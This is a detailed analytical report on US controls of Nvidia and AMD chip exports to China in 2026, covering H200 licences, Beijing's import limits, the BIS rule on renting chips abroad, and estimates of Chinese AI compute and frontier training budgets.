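The testing requirement also let the US government collect the 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so under the arrangement Nvidia shipped the chips to the United States and paid an import tariff before sending them on to China.

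Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested, according to data released by a House committee in November 2026 and reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Since AMD's chip is roughly comparable to the H200, these approvals covered about as much compute as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

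BIS approved all 150,000 chips Tencent asked for and all 43,000 Baidu asked for, but only 75,000 of the about 950,000 Alibaba asked for, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. These three and the carmaker BYD, which was approved for 4,000, are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that McGuire questioned whether BIS had seriously reviewed the security risks. But of the four companies, only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales.

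About ten Chinese companies had US permission by May, but none had received any chips, according to Outlook India. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

Beijing was the main obstacle by then. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, and officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to CNA. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

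| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD's requests to BIS | more than 3.4 million |
| BIS approvals by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported limit | possibly under 200,000 |
| H200s that several large companies obtained | about 10,000 each |

If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 H100e, well below the lowest estimate of smuggling up to 2025.

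The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. Business Today puts the previous quarter's share at under 1%, so the two quarters together come to less than $3.5 billion. That is under $6,000 per chip, about half of what China paid for the far weaker H20. Nvidia may not have recorded the revenue yet, the chips may have come through other sellers, or Reuters' two sources may have been wrong about the number.

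### Nvidia stops shipping

CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reports that Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 while facing allegations of an affair with an executive of Megaspeed. Four days later, BIS issued a rule against Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The timing suggests political pressure, but Nvidia may simply be retiring an old product, since Kress later told CNBC that it no longer ships H200s anywhere, as Minval Politika's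 *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* reports. China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The halt doesn't affect the chips in Hong Kong. If the reported number is right, Beijing could add 600,000 H100e to China's stock by approving their import, more than all the foreign compute China had bought legally by 2025. Washington hasn't withdrawn the licensing policy. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

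### The orders for RTX cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, according to an October Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The companies want the cards mainly for inference, and buying them requires no special permission from Washington.

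Only a small share of these cards may arrive. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they requested, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027, while Chinese orders exceeded 6 million. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the orders probably overstate demand. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026) says Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027.

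Beijing could also block the cards. The 5500 performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, an earlier export model that Chinese regulators banned in 2025.

### Whether Nvidia sales slow Huawei

Huang argued that American chipmakers should keep selling to China because their absence helps Chinese competitors. In April 2026 he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips keep writing code for CUDA, and Huawei loses revenue and customers who would help it find faults in its software. In a related argument, Kessler said in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

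Khan and colleagues reply that a Chinese chipmaker loses no sales to Nvidia if it already sells everything it can make, so each imported chip adds to China's compute. They also expected Beijing to keep supporting domestic chips through procurement rules and import limits, whatever Washington did. They estimated that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% extra cost. They also estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US lead in AI compute produced in 2026 would have been 21 to 49 times. Unrestricted H200 sales would have cut it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

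Buyers' behaviour mostly supports Khan and colleagues on whether imports replace Chinese chips. Huawei could not meet domestic demand in 2026, and Ascend prices rose. Chinese companies sought millions of Nvidia chips in the same year that DeepSeek planned to install 160,000 Ascends. An extra H200 was therefore very unlikely to leave a Huawei chip unsold, but it could have replaced a smuggled chip. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, so legal sales may add somewhat less to China's compute than the chips themselves provide.

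But Khan and colleagues and McGuire both misjudged how Beijing would respond to better chips. Khan and colleagues pointed out in December 2025 that China had no chip equal to the H200 and had not restricted it, and expected companies to buy large numbers. McGuire thought that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. China then got permission to buy the H200, a much better chip, and kept most of them out. Beijing could still have been bargaining for Blackwells, and in November Chinese officials warned Washington against new export limits. Still, a government that only wanted as much compute as possible would have let the H200s in.

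Beijing's limits also lend some support to Huang's premise. If Nvidia sales had no effect on domestic chipmakers, Chinese officials would have had little reason to restrict those sales. They were strictest about inference, where Ascends are most competitive, and more willing to allow H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. This suggests they expected Nvidia to take customers from Chinese companies where both could do the same job. But the limits make Huang's policy hard to carry out, because Beijing can stop the sales whenever they threaten its own industry.

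Market share data don't settle whether the controls helped Nvidia's Chinese rivals, though Huang could cite them as proof that they did. IDC estimates that Chinese companies had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia had 55%, down from the 95% it claims to have had before the controls. But a Chinese company's share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if the Chinese company makes no more chips than before. Memory and wafer supply limited Huawei's output, and having more customers could not have increased that supply quickly.

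Huang's argument could become stronger later in the decade. If Chinese production catches up with demand, each Nvidia sale would be more likely to replace a Huawei sale, and developers' existing software would influence which chip they choose. DeepSeek's work on Ascend software suggests the shift away from CUDA has already begun. It started before the H200 sales, and neither the licences nor the few chips that arrived seem to have slowed it.

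## Nvidia chips rented abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese developers can also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. A company in Beijing can rent part of a data centre in Malaysia, send its code and training data there, train a model and download the weights. US law appeared to allow such rentals until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for large ones.

### Why renting seemed lawful

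US export rules apply when goods, software or technology are sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. A data centre that rents out computing time does not give its customer any of these. BIS once advised that such a service "would not be subject to the EAR" (its export regulations), according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the new rule, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

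The controls depended on who owned the chips. The October 2023 revision already applied to chips going to Chinese companies abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave cloud providers as an example. But a Malaysian or American company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. The revision covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that it didn't expressly include chips when only their computing time went to China.

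The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import and therefore rent out. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned suppliers about data centres that train models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS would treat such training as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The warning gave suppliers a reason to ask questions, but it didn't ban ordinary commercial rentals. A year later, under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), legitimate data-centre operators could still use the chips they had.

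### ByteDance and the data centres of Southeast Asia

As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but Chinese companies that could legally rent them abroad had less reason to take that risk.

Data-centre capacity grew fastest in Malaysia. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the country had added around three gigawatts in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought Microsoft and Oracle had built some of it, probably for ByteDance and other customers, and that ByteDance and other Chinese companies were directly responsible for much of the rest. Capacity is only a loose guide to AI compute because it includes ordinary servers.

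It can be hard to tell from outside who uses which chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research organisation RAND, said on the same programme that the Malaysian company YTL Power was building a large Nvidia cluster near Singapore, across the street from a data centre that the Chinese company GDS was running with YTL.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the largest known customer. Patel called it a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. One forecast was that its biggest cluster with Oracle, in Southeast Asia, would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s in the summer of 2026. That would be about 850,000 H100e, nearly as much as Huawei's whole output for the year.

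### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Compute rented abroad currently makes up an estimated fifth to almost a third of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the share at roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress projected that rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

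The institute's totals cover Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that they rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e. The shares in the table are the rented compute divided by these totals. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* makes a separate estimate with its own model.

| Estimate | Rented compute (H100e) | Share of China's AI compute |
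|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | ~1 million | ~22% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027, without the new rule | 2.8 million | ~32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | ~1.2 million | ~20% |
| Sigrid Wang, November 2026 | none given | ~30% |

None of these figures is very firm. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third. The drop to a fifth came with a new model, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies rented less. If the forecast for ByteDance's cluster with Oracle was right, that cluster alone would account for most of the institute's 1 million. Either the cluster is smaller than expected, other customers use part of it, or the institute's figure is too low.

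Analysts can count the chips that Nvidia and its rivals sell, but cloud companies don't publish lists of who uses them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* therefore starts from the total supply of AI chips, about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. It subtracts, among other things, sales to China, sales to companies that don't offer cloud services, and chips set aside for leading US developers. That leaves about 9 million H100e for anyone to rent. If Chinese companies use 1 to 1.2 million, they account for 11% to 13% of that pool. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know the real number either unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

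Rented chips are especially useful for frontier training because they sit in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips do, and many are from Nvidia's newer generations. When ChinaTalk counts only the compute that could train the most advanced models, the rented share rises from a fifth to a third. ChinaTalk also cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese developers used rented or smuggled Blackwell chips for six leading models.

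### From the Remote Access Security Act to a BIS rule

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law by November. WilmerHale writes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law to regulate rentals. BIS then issued a rule without waiting for the bill to become law.

The rule came four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over the scandal involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and that scandal probably explains much of the timing. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the US government had reportedly wanted to blacklist Megaspeed. ChinaTalk describes the rule as long delayed and says critics had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling a crackdown on smuggling.

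Even the announcement pointed to a disagreement inside the government. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

### What the rule requires

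The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of compute. The same applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. As under the 2023 revision, the rule also covers all these companies' subsidiaries abroad. The bureau released the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

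The threshold is a combined score of more than 12 million, using the BIS measure of speed times bits. The National Law Review calculates that an operator would exceed it with

- 758 Nvidia H100s or H200s;
- 574 AMD MI325Xs;
- 223 Nvidia B300s, or four full racks of them.

A cluster just below the threshold is small for a model developer. DeepSeek's 54-day training run for V3 would have taken almost five months on one. V4-Pro needed about three times as much compute as V3.

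BIS adds up everything that companies covered by the rule use at one data centre. It also adds together data centres that operate as one system, even if their only link is digital, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster across several buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It could use them to run models or small experiments, but it couldn't join them for a large training run without passing the threshold.

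The rule gives each company in the chain something to do:

1. A chip seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt.
2. A data-centre operator needs a licence before it gives Chinese customers more than the threshold, even if it bought the chips for other customers.
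3. An operator that was already above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it may lose access to US chips in future.

A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting chips through a middleman. The rule also covers a data centre whose customer trains models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

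BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts data centres that rent to Chinese companies only for recommendation systems, such as those choosing which products or videos a user sees, if the supplier reports the arrangement. ByteDance could therefore keep running TikTok's recommendations on rented chips. But the exemption excludes any system that generates new content, so it wouldn't cover training a chatbot.

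The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because the chips there have not left the country. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a large cluster in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore ship chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent a large cluster there to ByteDance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

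The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries. It removes some of the ways a foundry could show that a Chinese-designed chip was not a restricted AI chip, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company that loses its rented Nvidia chips will therefore find it even harder to replace them with its own designs unless SMIC manufactures them.

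### The claim that some rentals were already illegal

BIS also says that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. It interprets a chip as being "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total compute. BIS tells companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves.

This would put data centres built mainly for one Chinese customer at risk of penalties for past business. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". Those claims are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on cloud services and its support for a new law. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule.

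A court could eventually agree, but a data-centre operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has a strong reason not to sue the agency that licenses them. The legal doubts may therefore have little effect unless a large company decides that its Chinese business is worth the risk.

### First effects

Lenders and suppliers reacted within days. The Straits Times reports that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. A B300 costs about $40,000, so the loan would buy at most 12,000 chips, which is more than 50 times the threshold.

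Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He expected the next versions of the company's Hunyuan model to take longer to train. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that he thought it made no difference when a company had started leasing capacity abroad. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term plans for new data centres, though it was still assessing the rule. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that two other developers may release their next flagship models months late.

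The early reactions are better evidence about new capacity than about clusters already running. Chips in Malaysian data centres didn't stop working on 19 November, and BIS confirmed in December that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get their licences. Chinese companies will therefore probably first lose the growth that the Institute for Progress had expected for 2027, about 1.8 million H100e. They will lose the roughly one million H100e they already rent only if BIS refuses licences and operators comply.

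ChinaTalk estimates that cutting off rented compute would extend the US lead in AI by about six months. It also suggests that Xi Jinping may not mind the rule much. Beijing was already holding back H200 imports and urging companies to use Chinese chips, and the rule gives them another reason to do so. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times that he saw the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". He spoke anonymously and for himself, but his view is consistent with Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports.

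### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS can't see the chips and often has to trace their users through several layers of companies. Chinese owners could use new subsidiaries or intermediaries to hide their ownership, and a data centre's customer checks may be poor. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing rental contracts may not give operators the right to ask for the information they now need.

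Large rentals should still be easier to police than smuggling. A smuggler can split a shipment of chips among hundreds of buyers, but a frontier training cluster fills a building, draws a lot of power and needs regular deliveries of new hardware. Its owner also has to keep Nvidia and its server partners willing to sell. The suspended deliveries suggest suppliers take the threat seriously. Local governments could help too. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

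Political will may be the weaker point. According to ChinaTalk, BIS has named no factors for judging licence applications and expects only about a hundred more applications a year. It could approve many of them, as it did with the H200 earlier in the year. On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after pressure from President Trump, and ChinaTalk is now uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Nvidia may be more careful than before, since its board has set up a committee to oversee compliance with export controls.

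The rule could also increase smuggling, because a company that can no longer rent Blackwells in Johor has more reason to buy smuggled ones in Shenzhen. The new licences for five countries should make smuggled chips harder to get, but smugglers can also route them through other countries.

### Cloud companies and Huawei

American cloud companies will lose some business. The rule makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies manage, and Oracle is especially exposed if ByteDance is its largest customer, as SemiAnalysis believes. All operators will also have to spend more on checking their customers, many of whom have no connection to China.

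The loss looks manageable for the industry as a whole, because Chinese companies probably use little more than a tenth of the compute on the rental market. Operators can rent those chips to other customers while demand for AI compute stays high. The exemption in the five countries even favours American companies over local operators, who now need a licence for every advanced chip. A data centre built for one Chinese company would struggle more, because it would have to replace most of its revenue at once.

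Critics also worry that tighter controls drive Chinese companies towards Huawei. Analysts cited by The Straits Times expect the rule to turn Chinese chips from a backup plan into a priority. But Huawei already sells everything it can make, and the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent exceeds its estimated output for 2026. Rentals were expected to grow in 2027 by twice that output. Wang also considers Huawei's larger CloudMatrix 384 system, whose price she puts at $8 million, out of reach for smaller companies.

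The push towards Huawei may matter more later, because developers who expect to lose their rented Nvidia chips have good reason to start adapting their code to Ascend chips now, even if they have to wait a year for the hardware. Analysts quoted by Lin think Ascend systems could fill part of the gap by 2027, but they expect China's best models to fall further behind the American ones first.

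## How much compute Chinese developers have and what a frontier model needs

Chinese developers had access to roughly 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 and perhaps 4 to 6 million a year later. They could pretrain a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a tiny fraction of that. But the largest run with a published estimate took about fifty times as much compute as V4-Pro's pretraining, and developers also need chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users.

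### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk published the most complete count in April 2026, covering chips up to the end of 2025. The last column below updates it with rough figures from other estimates.

| Source | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | End of 2026 (H100e, rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 1.2 to 1.9 million |
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ~560,000 |
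| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ~920,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 1 to 1.2 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 3.7 to 4.6 million |

Huawei made 77% of the Chinese compute in the first column. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, came second with about 70,500 H100e.

For 2026, the low figure for Chinese chips uses the Institute for Progress's lowest estimate of Huawei's output, and the high figure uses Epoch AI's median. Both add 130,000 H100e for Cambricon, assuming the company delivers its planned 500,000 chips and they are no faster than its older ones. The figure for legal purchases assumes that ten companies each received 10,000 H200s. The smuggling figure uses the Institute for Progress's estimate, reported in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, that smuggled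 chips make up about a fifth of China's supply. The ranges in this column reflect only differences between sources, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Two other estimates of the total for late 2026 are higher than most of this range. The Institute for Progress estimates 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews. ChinaTalk's November model implies about 6 million, if the 1.2 million H100e that Chinese companies rent are a fifth of the total.

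ChinaTalk's overall range for 2025 is probably too wide. Its low and high ends match the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, but all four estimates are unlikely to be far off in the same direction.

The table may count some chips twice, once as rented and once as smuggled. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The company is also suspected of smuggling.

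The table doesn't include some chips, such as the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These are gaming and design cards that fall just under the US limits, and nobody seems to have converted their compute to H100e.

The estimates also convert chips into a common unit differently. ChinaTalk compares 8-bit speeds, while Epoch AI's 2026 figures account for fast 4-bit arithmetic. This difference can change the estimated compute of a rented Blackwell cluster by about a third.

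A Chinese government speech cited by a ChinaTalk reader put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, which offers a rough check on the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk finds inside China. The official figure equals 1.6 million H100e if it counts 16-bit operations, which is fairly close, but only 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

### Why the published shares differ

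Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. The Institute for Progress puts the share at a fifth, and it is a sixth in ChinaTalk's April count. Epoch AI estimates more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk does, but its share is higher mostly because its total leaves out rented chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. This total is narrower still, because it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Adding these brings it close to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, but this isn't independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

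Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. The Institute for Progress's estimates for the two add up to a little over 40%, and ChinaTalk's April figures add up to 52%. By any of these estimates, Chinese developers would lose a large part of their compute if the United States could fully enforce its rules.

### A forecast for 2026

Earlier in the year, Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 3.4 H100e per B300, that is about 1.1 million H100e, with a range of 0.5 to 2 million. He left out rented chips because the customer doesn't own them.

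He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of the total, or 650,000 H100e. Washington approved even more chips than that, but imports fell short because Beijing kept most of them out and Nvidia then stopped shipping.

Grunewald expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei's Ascend chips to supplying another 25%, or about 270,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 H100e, mostly because of the 950PR and leftover foreign memory.

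The two errors mostly cancel out. Adding 100,000 H200s to Epoch AI's figure for Huawei gives 980,000 H100e, not counting smuggled chips or chips from other Chinese designers. Grunewald's total may therefore be about right or somewhat low, but Huawei would supply most of the compute he expected from Nvidia. That substitution is better for China's independence than for its largest training runs, because the H200 has more memory bandwidth than any 2026 Ascend chip and runs the mature CUDA software.

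### Comparison with American supply

Epoch AI estimates that Google held about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total and nearly twice what all Chinese companies could use. Google's own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these. The five largest American data-centre companies together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute.

Individual model developers are a fairer comparison than Google, which also rents chips to others. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably had over 1 million. OpenAI therefore had about 60% as much compute as ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and every other Chinese user combined.

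Single American sites are also on a similar scale to China's national output. The Stargate campus that Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold more than 300,000 B300-equivalents. That is about 1 million H100e, slightly more than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute is less certain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent. 80,000 Hours applies the same ratio to the two countries as a whole, but the estimate makes more sense as a comparison of labs. A country-wide ratio of 16 would give the US 74 million H100e, based on China's 4.6 million. The whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's 2026 output should add another 23 million.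 Even with Google's and Amazon's chips included, the American total would probably fall well short of 74 million.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a national ratio of about five, which is close to what the figures for the end of 2025 imply.

### Two training budgets

The rule of six operations per parameter per token, written as a formula, is

FLOP = 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

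For V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, this gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table assumes that a cluster does useful work at 35% of its peak 16-bit speed.

| | V4-Pro | Largest published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
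| Cluster | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Time | 32 days | 167 days |
| H100e-hours | 7.8 million | 401 million |

The assumed 35% utilization is about what the Shenzhen researchers achieved with V4 on Ascends, but it may be optimistic for a large run. Calculated the same way, Huawei's utilization with Pangu Ultra MoE was about 15%. At that rate, training V4-Pro on Ascends equivalent to 10,000 H100s would take 76 days, which is slower but not prohibitively so.

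A cluster of 10,000 H100e would use just over 1% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. China therefore has enough domestic chips to pretrain dozens of models of V4-Pro's size each year. Finding engineers who can keep an Ascend cluster running is probably a bigger problem at this scale.

A cluster of 100,000 H100e for the larger run would need about 127,000 Ascend 910Cs or 198,000 950DTs, more than 60% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The run would take 14 to 27 months on the cluster that Meituan says it used for LongCat-2.0, which probably equals 20,000 to 40,000 H100e. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs could finish it in about seven months at 35% utilisation, but the company reportedly intends to use them mainly for inference.

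No estimate exists for the closed American models of 2026. If the largest runs kept growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, a run in the second half of 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 200 times V4-Pro's pretraining. That would take nearly two years on 100,000 H100e. This is only an extrapolation, and growth may have slowed or developers may have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

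### Training, experiments and serving

The formula leaves out everything except pretraining. ChinaTalk tried to estimate the other uses by adding up China's AI workloads:

| Use | Chips needed (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Serving models and other inference, running continuously | 237,000 |
| The same, allowing for quiet hours and spare capacity | 431,000 |
| Training and experiments | 128,000 |
| Minimum number of installed chips | ~558,000 |

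ChinaTalk's estimate of training compute starts from DeepSeek's published figure of 2.8 million H800-hours for V3. ChinaTalk raises this by half because it suspects Chinese labs of understating their compute. It then assumes that five large companies, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military-linked organisations each train models at various scales, for a total of about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. Experiments beyond the main training runs account for only about 50 million of those hours.

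A single run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the biggest American runs, takes 401 million H100e-hours, a third more than this estimate for the whole country in a year. The estimate depends on ChinaTalk's guesses about how many models Chinese organisations train. Its allowance for experiments looks low, since a developer has to try many designs and data mixtures before committing to a large run.

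Inference takes more than three quarters of the minimum. Business customers who connect their own software to a model use about 50,000 H100e. Recommendation systems, surveillance, military uses and other unknowns account for nearly a third of inference, and ChinaTalk has little confidence in those figures. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual chatbot users use only about 1,000 H100e in total.

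ChinaTalk then divides the minimum by 20%, its guess at the share of the country's chips in use at any moment, and gets 2.8 million H100e. This matches its count of the supply, but the match is weak evidence because a guess of 10% would have given 5.6 million and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

Developers' complaints of a shortage would be odd if four fifths of the chips really were idle. Many of the idle chips may be old, in transit or spread over small data centres, which makes them useless to a lab that needs one large cluster. The workload estimate may also have left out a lot of demand.

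Demand has probably grown much faster than supply since then. ChinaTalk notes that worldwide AI token use grows about fivefold a year. If China's inference grew that fast in 2026 and its training stayed level, the minimum would rise from 558,000 to about 2.3 million H100e. That would be half of the Institute for Progress's total for the end of the year, up from a fifth a year earlier.

Serving a model can take more compute than training it. Reading or writing a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so a service running V4-Pro would match the model's pretraining compute after about 99 trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, that would take a little over three months. Serving needs more chip-hours than the arithmetic alone implies, because decode makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic units. Reinforcement learning also relies on decode, so it competes with serving for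 scarce HBM chips.

### How a compute gap becomes a capability lag

American developers have far more compute, but Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by months. One explanation is that the compute gap has yet to have its full effect, and that the lag will grow as frontier training runs become more expensive. The other is that followers can copy, economise and learn from others' mistakes, so they don't need to match the leader's spending.

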